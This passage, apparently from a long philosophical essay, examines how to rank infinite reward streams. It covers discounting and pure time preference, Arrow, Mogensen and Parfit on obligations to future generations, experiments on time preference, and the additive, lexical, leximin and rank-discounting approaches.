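Diamond's kind of continuity doesn't have this effect. Under it, a stream whose only reward is a 1 at step n is at distance 1 from the zero stream for every n, whereas in the product topology it approaches the zero stream as n grows. Discounting is less extreme than eventual blindness, because a reward of 2/γⁿ after n steps of delay always outweighs a reward of 1 now. But when rewards have a fixed ceiling, discounting is continuous in the product topology, so it has the same guarantee of a best plan and the same disregard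 for whatever happens after a late enough date.

In *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden meet Chichilnisky's main conditions without a separate term for the far future. In a simple version of their approach, let S be the score of everything after the first step, computed by the same rule as the score of the whole stream. If the first reward is no higher than S, the whole stream's score is 1−β times the first reward plus β times S. If the first reward is higher than S, it is ignored and the score is S. On streams whose rewards never fall, this is the same as discounting with γ = β.

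This score is explicit, complete and stationary. With β = 0.9, it gives 0.243 to every plan to replant, whatever the date, and 1 to never replanting, so the orchard owner again has a best plan. The owner turns down a permanent doubling of rewards because of 20 empty steps, but with β = 0.99 would replant at once. The score also violates the Pareto principle, because it gives the front-loaded and alternating streams 0, the same as a stream of zeros.

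## Whether a reward is worth more for coming earlier

Discounting gives a complete and explicit ranking, but it gives up time neutrality. How much that matters depends on whether a reward is worth more simply because it comes earlier. Many of the usual reasons for preferring early rewards concern other things that tend to accompany an early date, such as interest, safety or need. Pure time preference is the preference for earlier rewards that remains after accounting for these.

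### Reasons that only go with an early date

Money received early can earn interest, which is a reason to discount later rewards, but the economist Tyler Cowen notes that this argument doesn't require pure time preference in the traditional sense. Choosing an interest rate is also hard. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, notes that the United States government officially used a rate of 10 per cent for twenty years and then lowered it to 7 per cent. Short-term treasury bills, which carry little risk, earned about 1 per cent a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978. A benefit of 1 in fifty years has a present value of 0.61 at 1 per cent and less than 0.01 at 10 per cent.

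An extra pound is also worth less to people who are richer. Economists combine this effect with pure time preference in a formula named after Ramsey:

discount rate for spending = ρ + θg

Here ρ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the yearly growth in spending per person, and θ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If θ is 1.5, a 1 per cent rise in spending lowers the value of an extra pound by about 1.5 per cent. With growth of 2 per cent, θg is 3 per cent. If spending shrank by 1 per cent a year instead, θg would be −1.5 per cent, and this effect alone would make later pounds worth more than present ones. Reward streams already include it.

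Risk can also justify giving later rewards less weight, as in the survival reading of discounting. Minz Woo (2013), in *Discounting for Epistemic Reasons*, adds uncertainty about whether society will change radically. Suppose there is an even chance that such a change will make a new canal useless from a certain date. We should then halve the canal's expected rewards after that date, but we have no reason to halve rewards that the change would not affect.

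The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that when something happens doesn't matter morally in itself. He wanted to abandon the discount rate because distance in time corresponds only roughly to the facts that do matter. Rules for nuclear waste come close to abandoning it. Arrow notes that some require a low probability of a leak over the next ten thousand years, whereas even a modest discount rate would give almost no weight to deaths more than a few centuries away.

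In *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that the economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern disagreed about how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions mainly because they discounted the future differently. Nordhaus used a pure time preference of 1.5 per cent a year. Stern used 0.1 per cent, and only to account for the risk of human extinction. Arrow tentatively suggested about 1 per cent.

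| Yearly rate | Weight of a reward after 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.5% | 0.61 | 0.083 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.0069 |
| 1.5% | 0.23 | 0.00058 |

### The case for time neutrality

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended time neutrality both within a life and between people. He thought it unreasonable to care less about a moment in one's own life merely because it comes later. He also argued that, from an impartial point of view, the date at which someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness. One can accept either claim without the other, since people who neglect their own future harm themselves, while a generation that neglects the future harms those who live later.

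The main argument for neutrality between generations is that we may treat people differently in moral judgements only because of relevant differences between them. Arrow accepts that later people's greater wealth would be a relevant difference, but not that living later is one. With a pure time preference of 2 per cent a year, a life that starts in 35 years counts for half as much as an identical life that starts today. Ramsey called this kind of discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Roy Harrod called pure time preference "a polite expression for rapacity". Even Koopmans, whose axioms lead to discounting, said he had an ethical preference for neutrality between generations.

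Nordhaus suggested that Stern's position came from the British utilitarian tradition, but Mogensen points out that critics of utilitarianism share it. John Rawls, perhaps the best known of them, thought pure time preference was no reason to discount future well-being. Simon Caney argues that when a person lives doesn't make them less deserving or their needs less pressing.

John Broome's *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* surveys how economists and philosophers have approached our responsibility to later generations. Elsewhere, according to Mogensen, Broome objects that a planner whose weights depend on the current date will value the same stream in conflicting ways at different dates, and can foresee this. As we saw, geometric weights avoid this conflict for choices between future rewards, but it can return if past rewards count too. Suppose a planner gives people less weight the further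 they are from the present, at the same rate in either direction. In 2000, the planner weighs a life in 1950 and a life in 2050 equally, but by 2050 the planner gives the later life far more weight.

For endless streams, time neutrality also conflicts with other axioms, as the previous section showed. This conflict doesn't show that later people matter less, though Arrow thought Koopmans's version of it was a crushing answer to defenders of time neutrality such as Ramsey. Ord considers it premature to adopt pure time preference to avoid infinite totals, because doing so also changes how we rank finite streams, which we can already compare by adding up their rewards.

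The case for ignoring timing within one life is that a later pain hurts just as much when it comes. Someone who avoids an hour of pain today by accepting two hours next month will suffer more overall. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) replies on behalf of utilitarians who count satisfying any preference, whatever its grounds. Preferring earlier rewards may be irrational, but so is caring about the Knicks, a basketball team, and these utilitarians count both preferences. The reply doesn't extend to trades between generations, because those involve different people and no single person's preference covers them. Even within one life the reply is incomplete, because the person will also have preferences next month and may then wish they had chosen the shorter pain.

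### Weaker ties to one's later self

Another defence of discounting within a life is that people change. Memories fade and characters shift, so a person may have much less in common with their self in forty years than with their self tomorrow. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, says the best justification of discounting is roughly that there will be "less of you around" to enjoy the distant future. But he argues that the standard version of this defence can justify only a form of discounting that other people could exploit.

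The standard version gives two reasons to care about one's future self. One is psychological connectedness, meaning direct links such as memories, and the other is psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of such links. Connectedness fades, but continuity can last as long as the person does. If each provides half of one's concern and connectedness fades by 10 per cent per step, a reward after t steps has weight 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ.

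An agent with these weights prefers 10 now to 10.4 next step, because the 10.4 is worth only 9.88. If both rewards are twenty steps further away, the agent prefers the 10.4, which is then worth 5.77, while the 10 is worth 5.61. Someone could charge the agent a small fee to exchange the 10 for the 10.4 while both are far off, and another fee to reverse the exchange when the 10 is available. The agent would end up with the original 10, minus both fees.

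If only connectedness mattered and it faded at a constant rate, the weights would be geometric and the agent would keep to its plans. But people change at uneven rates. Someone who changed completely in a year would have reason to discount heavily over that year, while someone who hardly changed in thirty years would have little reason to discount at all. Because the weights would depend on connectedness, this isn't strictly pure time preference. Weak connectedness can also be a reason for more care, because if one's self at seventy is almost another person, ruining that person's health is more like harming someone else than like imprudence.

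### Special concern for people near in time

Most people care more about their own children than about strangers, without thinking that strangers have a lower moral status. Mogensen uses this point to answer Caney. Philosophers call reasons for such partiality agent-relative, because they depend on who is acting. The next generation are our children, the one after that our grandchildren, and so on. We might therefore have reason to give each generation less weight than the one before, which Mogensen calls discounting for kinship.

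Mogensen discusses two objections from Parfit. The first is that special ties make no difference to whether we may inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, since it seems worse to turn a runaway trolley towards one's own child than towards a stranger. The second is that kinship only adds to the concern we owe everyone, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a living stranger. A constant discount rate eventually violates this. At 1.5 per cent a year, people living in 500 years count 1/1,710 as much as people living now. To justify this by kinship, we would have to value one of ourselves as much as 1,710 living strangers.

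Mogensen accepts the limit, so his rate of pure time preference must fall towards zero. A falling rate makes a society's plans inconsistent over time, but he doesn't regard this as a fault. Later generations are different people with different ties, so he sees no reason they should rank streams as earlier generations do.

Kinship also covers only one's own descendants. A rich country that can help poor countries either now or in a century is choosing between two groups of strangers, so kinship gives it no reason to prefer the earlier group. Mogensen replies that climate policy is a decision for humanity as a whole. In his example, Hiroko's child, Nadezhda's child and a stranger are all drowning. The two parents can save any two of the three, but only by acting together. Neither parent has a reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save their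 own two children. In the same way, everyone alive today might together have more reason to favour the next generation than later ones. Mogensen leaves open what kind of group this is and how it acquires reasons that its members lack.

Humanity as a whole has no living strangers, but Mogensen thinks there is still a limit to how little weight it can give later generations. If we discovered humans on another planet, we would have to give their welfare some weight, and it is morally arbitrary that no such people exist. He suggests the weight of later generations should probably never fall below 1/500.

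In Arrow's simpler proposal, each generation gives itself a weight of 1 and gives all later generations the same lower weight. A generation 100 years from now therefore counts as much as one 1,000 years from now. Arrow bases this on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people may give their own interests extra weight.

Each generation will favour itself when its turn comes, and earlier generations can't control how much it saves. Arrow cites work from 1968 by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak on this game between generations. In the game, generations save roughly as much over time as they would if everyone discounted at a constant rate, and Arrow takes this as support for pure time preference. But the result describes how much generations will save, which doesn't settle whether they should save that much. Each generation in the game would like its successors to save more than they will.

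### How much neutrality demands

Economists often defend pure time preference by pointing to the sacrifices that neutrality would require. Suppose an agent that weighs all steps equally can give up 1,000,000 now in return for 0.01 at every later step. It recovers the loss after 100 million steps and then gains without limit, so it accepts. It would also accept a larger loss or a smaller permanent gain. Arrow similarly argues that, if all generations count equally, the first should give up almost its whole income when each unit it gives up brings every later generation a small benefit.

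Arrow also considers a more realistic model, in which every generation can invest. Capital K produces an income of αK a year, which people either spend or save. As spending rises, its reward increases towards a ceiling. Without pure time preference, Ramsey's formula implies that spending should grow at the rate g for which θg equals the return α, so g = α/θ. Capital must grow at the same rate, which requires saving (α/θ)K a year, or a fraction 1/θ of income.

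Arrow cites estimates that put θ at 1.5 or less, so every generation would have to save at least two-thirds of its income. He calls this "an incredible and unacceptable strain" on the present generation and concludes that pure time preference must be positive. Ramsey had also admitted that his rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

In this model, however, a small amount of pure time preference doesn't remove the problem. If the rate of pure time preference is ρ, spending should grow at (α−ρ)/θ, so the savings rate is (1−ρ/α)/θ. The table gives the savings rate when capital earns 5 per cent.

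| Pure time preference | Savings rate if θ = 1.5 | If θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 25% |
| 1% | 53% | 20% |
| 3% | 27% | 10% |

Arrow's suggested rate of pure time preference, about 1 per cent, would still require people to save more than half of their income. Raising θ to 4 lowers the savings rate much further, even with no pure time preference. An extra pound is then worth only 1/16 as much to someone twice as rich, compared with about 1/3 when θ is 1.5. Not everyone will accept such a steep fall, but it depends only on how rich people are, regardless of when they live.

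Risk can also reduce the sacrifice a time-neutral agent should make. If the rewards have a 0.1 per cent risk of stopping at each step, the permanent gain of 0.01 has an expected total of only about 10, so the agent should give up at most that much for it. The agent should give up 1,000,000 only if the risk is below one in 100 million per step. This reply works only if the agent is confident about the risk. If the agent thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that the risk is only one in 100 billion, the expected gain is at least 10 million, so giving up 1,000,000 is again worthwhile.

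A different reply is that the sacrifice would lead to a better stream, but nobody has a duty to make it. Many people similarly think that giving most of one's income to charity might be best but isn't morally required. Arrow himself says that people need not comply fully with impartial morality. If so, we can limit how much each generation must give up and still rank the streams neutrally.

Pure time preference is a poor substitute for such a limit, because it also discounts distant benefits that require very little sacrifice. The blog Healthcare Economist compares a small sacrifice that prevents a minor catastrophe soon with the same sacrifice to prevent a major one in the distant future. Suppose the minor catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm in ten years and the major one 100,000 units in 500 years. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, preventing them is worth about 905 and 690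 units today. Someone who discounts at this rate would therefore prevent the minor one, although the same sacrifice would prevent a catastrophe a hundred times worse.

Discounting can still require huge sacrifices when the gains are large enough. With γ = 0.99, an agent should give up 1,000,000 for any permanent gain of more than about 10,100 per step. Discounting for kinship limits sacrifice even less. If all later steps have a weight of 1/500, the agent should still give up 1,000,000 for a permanent gain of 0.01 per step, although making up the loss takes 50 billion steps instead of the 100 million it would take without discounting. Mogensen agrees that kinship alone doesn't remove the worry about excessive sacrifice.

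When one immortal agent receives the whole stream, it makes no sacrifice for anyone else, so the limits of duty don't apply. If the trade still seems bad, this could be because we doubt that the rewards will continue for 100 million steps, or because we can't imagine a period that long.

### How people choose between early and late rewards

Some experiments test whether people's preferences change as rewards get closer. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, offered people real rewards. As the delays got shorter, 34 of 36 participants switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one, as hyperbolic weights predict. Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, tested 13,629 people in 61 countries and found consistent departures from constant discounting.

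Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, tested the same people on different dates and found that only about half kept to their choices. About half of those who changed their choices had treated near and distant pairs of rewards alike, so a bias towards the present can't explain all the changes.

Choices between earlier and later payments in experiments don't isolate pure time preference. Participants may doubt that the experimenter will pay later, or may need the money now. Either would give them a reason to prefer the earlier payment, even if they give rewards at all time steps equal weight.

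When people choose between whole sequences of rewards, they often prefer the better rewards to come later. In *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?*, Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991) asked adults to choose between otherwise identical jobs that paid the same total over several years. Most preferred rising wages to falling or constant ones, although with falling wages they could have saved the extra early money and earned interest. The preference was weaker when the money was rental income instead of wages.

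In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 95 Harvard students about free dinners. Of those who preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, 80 per cent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they were to have both, a month apart, 57 per cent chose the Greek one first. Loewenstein and Prelec also asked people to arrange visits to friends and to an unpleasant aunt. When the visits were a week apart, 90 per cent chose to see the aunt first, but only 52 per cent did when the gap was 26 weeks.

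People also prefer improvement when the experience is painful. Frederick and his co-authors describe a study by Gretchen Chapman in which people compared headaches that got better with headaches that got worse but involved the same total pain. For durations from an hour to 20 years, between 82 and 92 per cent preferred the headaches that got better.

These results weaken the argument that planners should discount because people prefer earlier rewards. Many of the students wanted the French dinner sooner when it was offered on its own but later when it was part of a pair, so no single discount rate describes both choices. The results don't show that people give later rewards more weight, though. Someone who saves the better dinner for last can look forward to it for a month, and that pleasure is itself an earlier reward.

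People's views about later generations don't fit a constant rate either. Arrow cites a 1994 survey by Maureen Cropper and two colleagues in which people gave returns in 100 years only slightly more weight than returns in 200 years. A constant rate of 1 per cent would give the earlier returns 2.7 times as much weight. The answers are closer to Arrow's proposal. But even if everyone agreed on these weights, they could still be unfair to people who had no say in them.

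### What experts recommend

The economist Martin Weitzman had earlier asked more than 2,000 economists what overall interest rate to use in climate policy, and their answers ranged from −3 to 27 per cent. He didn't ask for their reasons, so Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, asked about pure time preference separately. They identified 627 potential experts who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000, and by November 2014 they had usable responses from 197 of them.

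Of the 180 respondents who gave a rate of pure time preference, 38 per cent chose a value between 0 and 0.1 per cent. The most common answer was 0, the median was 0.5 per cent and the highest was 8 per cent. A few high answers raised the mean to 1.1 per cent. Drupp and colleagues did not find the broad consensus for a rate of zero or close to it that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported.

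The experts agreed more about the overall discount rate for public projects. The median recommendation was 2 per cent, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable. Few simply applied Ramsey's formula. With their own values for growth, θ and pure time preference, the formula gives an average of 3.48 per cent, but their average recommendation was 2.27 per cent. Experts whose pure time preference was one percentage point higher recommended an overall rate only about a third of a point higher. Many mentioned other considerations, such as uncertainty and the growing scarcity of environmental goods.

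Only 30 per cent of the potential experts gave figures, although Drupp and colleagues found no systematic bias from those who didn't reply. A government that needs a single rate might reasonably use the median, 0.5 per cent, as a compromise. But the median isn't evidence that this rate is right, since the experts who chose zero and those who chose 2 per cent disagree about what is fair to later generations.

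A later survey, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, compares the two professions. Their agreement is some support for the policies, but it doesn't favour any particular rate of pure time preference.

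## One large early reward against many small ones

Someone who doesn't care when rewards arrive may still prefer the stream (100,0,0,…) to (1,1,1,…), because 100 is a large reward and each 1 is a small one. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether enough small rewards always outweigh a large one.

On the additive view, enough small rewards outweigh one large reward, so 101 rewards of 1 are better than a single reward of 100. The best argument for this view is that the small rewards are all equally good. If each adds the same amount to the value of a stream, enough of them will add more than any single large reward. Anyone who measures both kinds of reward on one scale and denies this must say that after some number of 1s, further 1s add less than before, or nothing.

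The added amounts must shrink so fast that their sum never passes some ceiling, even though the millionth reward is just as pleasant as the first. If the nth reward of 1 added only 1/n, the amounts would shrink, but the total would still pass 100 after about 1.5 × 10⁴³ rewards.

As we saw when comparing running totals, time neutrality, additivity and the Pareto principle together imply that the constant stream is better. Someone who prefers the 100 because it is large, not because it comes early, must reject additivity or the Pareto principle, most naturally additivity. They must say that moving a unit from the 100 to an empty step can make the stream worse.

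### Confusing rewards with goods

Many people find it easier to imagine 100 pounds or 100 meals than a reward of 100, and this can mislead them in either direction.

Suppose the numbers are units of food, and reward is the square root of the amount eaten. Eating 100 units at once gives a reward of 10, while eating one unit at each of 100 steps gives a total of 100. The constant supply is therefore ahead from step 11 instead of step 101. If the food doesn't spoil, someone who receives all 100 units at the start can spread them out. Eating a hundredth of a unit at each of 10,000 steps gives a total reward of 1,000.

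If the numbers are already rewards, spreading them over more steps doesn't increase the total. A reward of 100 at one step and a reward of 1 at each of 100 steps both total 100. Taking the square root again would count diminishing returns twice, since a reward of 100 already stands for 10,000 units eaten at one step.

The option to invest makes the early 100 look better than it is. Someone who receives 100 pounds and invests it at 1 per cent per step can spend 1 pound at every later step for ever. At 2 per cent, they can spend 1 pound immediately, invest the other 99, and spend 1.98 at every later step. This stream, (1, 1.98, 1.98, …), is better than the constant stream by the Pareto principle. The same plan beats the constant stream at any interest rate above 1/99, or about 1.01 per cent.

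Interest is a reason to prefer getting 100 pounds early, but not a reward of 100, since an hour of enjoyment can't earn interest. If the money can be invested, its owner can choose other streams besides the front-loaded one.

### Oysters, Haydn and the Drab Eternity

Some philosophers reject the additive answer even when the numbers measure how good each step is. Their main evidence is a set of comparisons between a very long but dull life and a short but excellent one.

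The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart used one of these cases to defend addition. As Kraut (2017) describes in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, McTaggart compared a human life of a million years, full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure, with an "oyster-like" life that has very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. He held that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and would eventually be a million times better. If a year of the human life is worth 1,000,000 and a year of the oyster-like life is worth 1, the two lives are equally good when the oyster-like life has lasted a trillion years.

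In Roger Crisp's version, a soul waiting to be born can have the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who had great success and died at 77. Or it can be an oyster, which feels only mild bodily pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. Many people would choose to be Haydn, however long the oyster lives.

Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, imagined choosing between two futures for himself. One is the Century of Ecstasy, 100 years of extremely high quality. The other is the Drab Eternity, an endless life that is always barely worth living, in which nothing is bad but the only good things are muzak and potatoes. On the additive view, the century has a finite value and each drab day adds the same small amount, so the Drab Eternity must eventually be better. Parfit preferred the century and thought many people would agree. He denied that the two kinds of value lie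 on the same scale, so he didn't think this preference was a mistake about quantities.

A defender of addition can reply that we are bad at imagining such long periods. Parfit himself thought we can't test a principle with a case we can't imagine, so he dismissed the philosopher Robert Nozick's "Utility Monster", a being whose life would have to be millions of times as good as ours. He thought enormous numbers of drab lives were different, because we can imagine one such life and then only need to imagine that there are very many. But we may be unable to imagine "very many". A century has about 36,500 days, and few people have any sense of how that compares with a trillion.

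People may also imagine boredom without noticing that they have added it to the case. A person who found the potatoes unbearable after a thousand years would no longer have a life worth living, so the case requires that this never happens. These replies make our preference for the century weaker evidence against addition, but they don't fully explain the preference. Kraut says he would still judge the oyster's life inferior even if its pleasure never faded.

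### How the small gains might fail to add up

Kraut sets out four ways to resist McTaggart's conclusion. One is to deny that the good in each of the oyster's days adds up. An oyster may want to eat now, but it has no idea of itself as something that will exist tomorrow. On this view, it has a good today and another tomorrow, but never more good over time.

McTaggart (1908), in *The Individualism of Value*, had already argued that a conscious state can have value even if the being in that state doesn't know it. A kitten's happiness can be good although the kitten has no thoughts about value. He said that a whole life could also have value without the person recognising it, which seems true. In any case, denying that the oyster's days add up does not help with the Drab Eternity, because Parfit would know that he was going to live for ever.

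Another possibility is that the oyster's pleasure stops being good for it after some number of days. This is hard to accept if the pleasure feels the same the day before the limit and the day after.

In a gentler version, the value of each repetition shrinks towards zero. Suppose each reward of a given size is worth 2 per cent less than the previous reward of that size. An endless stream of 1s is then worth only 50, so a single 100 is better. This sum equals a discounted sum with γ = 0.98, but the weights depend on how many times a reward has already occurred rather than on when it arrives.

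This rule also affects ordinary finite choices. It ranks 35 rewards of 2 above any number of rewards of 1, even a billion, because the 2s are worth about 50.7 and the 1s can never total that much. Ord objects similarly to decision theorists who put a ceiling on utility to avoid infinite expected values, since they then have to change their values even in finite cases. A slower decline raises the ceiling, but if it removes the ceiling, the 1s eventually outweigh the 100.

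Kraut prefers the remaining possibility, that human goods belong to a higher order than the oyster's pleasure. He compares the two lives to two students, and says that one who writes C papers is a worse student than one who writes fewer A papers, however many C papers the first one writes. But we judge students by the standard of their work, not by the total value of their papers, so an extra C paper doesn't make someone a better student, whereas each extra day of mild pleasure is supposed to make the oyster's life better. The comparison therefore gives more support to judging lives by their average quality than to Kraut's view.

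### Lexical priority

A good has lexical priority over a lesser good if no amount of the lesser good is as valuable. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when the first letters are the same.

Kraut claims only that a sufficient amount of the higher good is better than any amount of the lower, so an hour of Haydn's life might not be enough. A stronger claim is that even the smallest amount of the higher good is better than any amount of the lower. Parfit gives the example of Cardinal Newman, who believed that one minor sin was worse than any amount of pain, even if all mankind suffered extreme agony.

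*Higher Pleasures*, an essay that discusses Crisp's view, argues that the stronger claim need not require giving up every lower pleasure for the slightest gain in a higher one, though it seems to. If good judges want a well-rounded life, knowing that one has it could itself be a higher pleasure, and getting it would take some lower pleasures. The essay also objects to the alternative of letting quality matter only to a life as a whole, because that would give too much value to the life of an oyster that becomes Haydn for one day and then turns back into an oyster.

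Lexical priority is also hard to express in a reward stream. With Ord's infinite numbers, an endless stream of 1s is worth ω and an endless stream of 1,000s is worth 1,000ω. For the Century of Ecstasy to be better than any such stream, it would have to be worth more than every finite multiple of ω, perhaps ω². But the first reward in the front-loaded stream is only 100, which is by definition 100 times as good as a reward of 1 at the same step. Someone who thinks the first reward has lexical priority over the 1s should therefore say that 100 was the wrong number for it.

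### A chain of small steps

The most serious objection to lexical priority is that we can get from one large reward to many small ones through a series of apparent improvements. Two rewards of 99 seem better than one reward of 100, since each is only slightly smaller and there are twice as many. We can then replace each 99 with two rewards of 98, each 98 with two of 97, and so on.

| Replacements | Number of rewards | Size of each |
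|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 99 |
| 2 | 4 | 98 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 90 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 99 | about 6 × 10²⁹ | 1 |

If every replacement is an improvement, then by transitivity the last row is better than the first. Anyone who accepts transitivity but rejects this conclusion must hold that at least one replacement is not an improvement.

Doubling the rewards more times at each stage doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose that for any number of rewards at one level, some larger number at the next level down is at least as good. Then we can repeat this step from 100 to 1 and find a number of 1s that is at least as good as the 100. So if no number of 1s is enough, and we can rank all these collections, there must be a sharp break where some number of rewards at one level is better than any number at the next level down. Using levels that differ by 0.01 instead of 1 wouldn't remove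 the break.

The rule that reduces each repetition by 2 per cent has such a break at every level. For example, under this rule 228 rewards of 100 are better than any number of rewards of 99. That break is no easier to believe when there are others like it at every level.

Parfit saw a problem with his own view. Haydn is not far below Mozart, other composers are not far below Haydn, and so on down to muzak, even though Mozart and muzak may seem to belong to different categories. He thought the same was true of most other good things in life, which makes it hard to defend the claim that the best things are worth more than any amount of what is nearly as good.

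While discussing population, he considered where the break might come. Adding up well-being leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of, say, ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. To avoid this, he suggested that losing one of the best things in life could make an outcome worse even if it brought great benefits. He thought this was plausible only near the top of the scale. Losing Mozart's music might be such a loss, but losing a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro* would not be if an even worse one remained. He admitted that this view sometimes seemed "crazy" to him, but he saw no other way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

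Each replacement in the chain is supposed to be a clear improvement, since it doubles the number of rewards. The chain may look like the old argument that removing one hair at a time can never make a man bald, but that argument relies on changes that supposedly make no difference. Parfit drew the same distinction when defending his own argument about populations against this comparison.

We could instead reject transitivity, but then an agent might accept 99 exchanges, each for something better, and end up with something worse than it started with. We could also leave some of the replacements unranked. We would then avoid saying that a slightly higher reward beats any number of slightly lower ones, but we would still need to say where the clear improvements end.

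The chain is much less of a problem for Newman, who could deny that pain turns into sin by small steps. But rewards on a numerical scale always have intermediate values, so anyone who ranks streams of such rewards has a strong reason to accept that enough 1s outweigh the 100.

### Rankings that favour the worst steps

We can also reject simple addition by giving more weight to low rewards than to high ones. This usually counts against the single large reward, because the rewards at the other steps are so low.

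The simplest such ranking is maximin, which compares only the lowest reward in each stream. The constant stream scores 1 and the front-loaded stream scores 0, so the constant stream is better. Under maximin, even the two-step stream (1,1) is better than (100,0), whereas under addition the 1s must continue for 101 steps to outweigh the 100.

The main objection is that maximin ignores everything except the lowest reward. The growing stream also has a lowest reward of 1, so it ties with the constant stream although it is better at every later step. This tie violates the Pareto principle. Some streams, such as (1, 1/2, 1/3, …), have no lowest reward, so the ranking has to use the level that the rewards approach.

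A refinement called leximin breaks such ties. It compares the lowest rewards first, then the second lowest, and so on. Lauwers explains how to extend it to endless streams in the same way as overtaking, using leximin instead of running totals to compare the first T steps.

This version of leximin ranks the growing stream first because its second-lowest reward is 2, while the constant stream's is 1. The constant stream comes second. From step 3 on, the alternating stream ranks above the front-loaded one because (1,0,1) has one zero and (100,0,0) has two. The order of the four test streams is therefore the same as under overtaking, and this version of leximin satisfies the Pareto principle.

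Leximin and overtaking disagree when the worst steps gain less than others lose. One of Lauwers's examples compares these two streams:

- 0.3 for 3,001 steps, then 0.5 for ever
- 0.2 for 2,000 steps, then 0.5 for ever

Relative to 0.5, the first stream loses 600.2 in total and the second loses 600, so overtaking favours the second. Leximin favours the first because its lowest reward is 0.3, while the second's is 0.2. It would still favour the first if the 0.3s lasted for a trillion steps and the second stream had only a single 0.2.

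Leximin thus gives lexical priority to avoiding the lowest rewards, and the chain argument also applies to it. Leximin ranks the constant stream above (0.9,100,100,…), so a loss of 0.1 at one step outweighs a gain of 99 at every later step. When the steps are generations, leximin avoids the excessive sacrifices that addition can require, but it does so by ruling out any sacrifice that would leave the generation making it the worst off, however much later generations would gain.

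The usual defence is that the generations that would gain 99 already have at least as much as the one that would lose 0.1, so in fairness they have a weaker claim to help. Leximin takes this idea to an extreme by satisfying a condition named after the economist Peter Hammond, under which narrowing the gap between a better-off step and a worse-off one never makes a stream worse. So (2,1) must be at least as good as (100,0), even though one step loses 98 and the other gains only 1. One can think the worse off have a stronger claim without going this far. The defence is also weaker when all the steps belong to one agent, because the agent who loses 0.1 at the first step also receives the later gains.

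Caring more about the worst steps doesn't necessarily support choosing Haydn's life. If the years after his death count as zeros, the oyster's life is better under maximin as soon as it outlives him. If only the years lived count, Haydn's life is better, provided his worst year is better than the oyster's. But then a life of one perfect day is better than a long life of perfect days with one slightly worse day. Parfit rejects similar reasoning about populations. If the worst-off people had never existed, the lowest level of well-being would be higher, but nobody would be better off.

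### Weighting steps by rank

Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, develop rank-discounting, the rule mentioned earlier that sorts a stream's rewards from worst to best and discounts by position. It lies between addition and leximin. If s₁ is the lowest reward in a stream, s₂ the second lowest, and so on, the score is

(1−β)(s₁ + βs₂ + β²s₃ + …),

where β is a number between 0 and 1. The lowest reward gets the most weight, wherever it comes in the stream. If β is close to 0, almost all the weight falls on the lowest reward, and if β is close to 1, the weights are almost equal.

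Suppose the constant and front-loaded streams both end after T steps. The table shows how large T must be for the constant stream to be better.

| Ranking | Constant stream is better from T = |
|---|---|
| Maximin or leximin | 2 |
| Rank-discounting, β = 0.5 | 7 |
| Rank-discounting, β = 0.9 | 24 |
| Rank-discounting, β = 0.99 | 70 |
| Addition | 101 |

The square root measures how much reward someone gets from a good, while rank-discounting reflects the further view that a fair distribution of rewards matters, so using both is not the same as taking the square root twice. Someone who doesn't hold that view has no reason to use rank-discounting.

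If the front-loaded stream never ends, we can't sort it from worst to best, because infinitely many zeros come before the 100. Zuber and Asheim's rule ignores rewards above the stream's lower limit, so it gives the 100 no weight. Their theory covers only streams with a ceiling on rewards, which excludes the growing stream. However, that stream is already sorted, and the original formula gives it a score of 1/(1−β). A stream that grows to 100 and stays there is within the theory and has almost the same score when β is 0.9.

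| Stream | Maximin | Place under leximin | Rank-discounting, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 1 | 1st | 10 |
| Constant | 1 | 2nd | 1 |
| Front-loaded | 0 | last | 0 |

Rank-discounting allows trade-offs that leximin forbids. Under leximin, the constant stream is better than (0,1+g,1+g,…), however large the permanent gain g. When β is 0.9, rank-discounting ranks the second stream higher if g is more than 1/9. Since the rewards in both streams never fall, this is the same threshold as under ordinary discounting with γ = 0.9. The two methods differ when later generations are worse off, because rank-discounting then gives them more weight than the present one. Zuber and Asheim therefore see it as a way to justify discounting by fairness rather than by date.

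The main objection is that the front-loaded stream gets the same score as a stream of zeros. As with the long-run average, the reward of 100 doesn't affect the score, and raising it to a million wouldn't either. Zuber and Asheim reply that the ranking still satisfies the Pareto principle for streams that can be sorted from worst to best. In those streams, every generation's reward affects the score because only finitely many other generations have less. They also want all rearrangements of a stream to be equally good, which, as we saw, conflicts with the Pareto principle for some streams.

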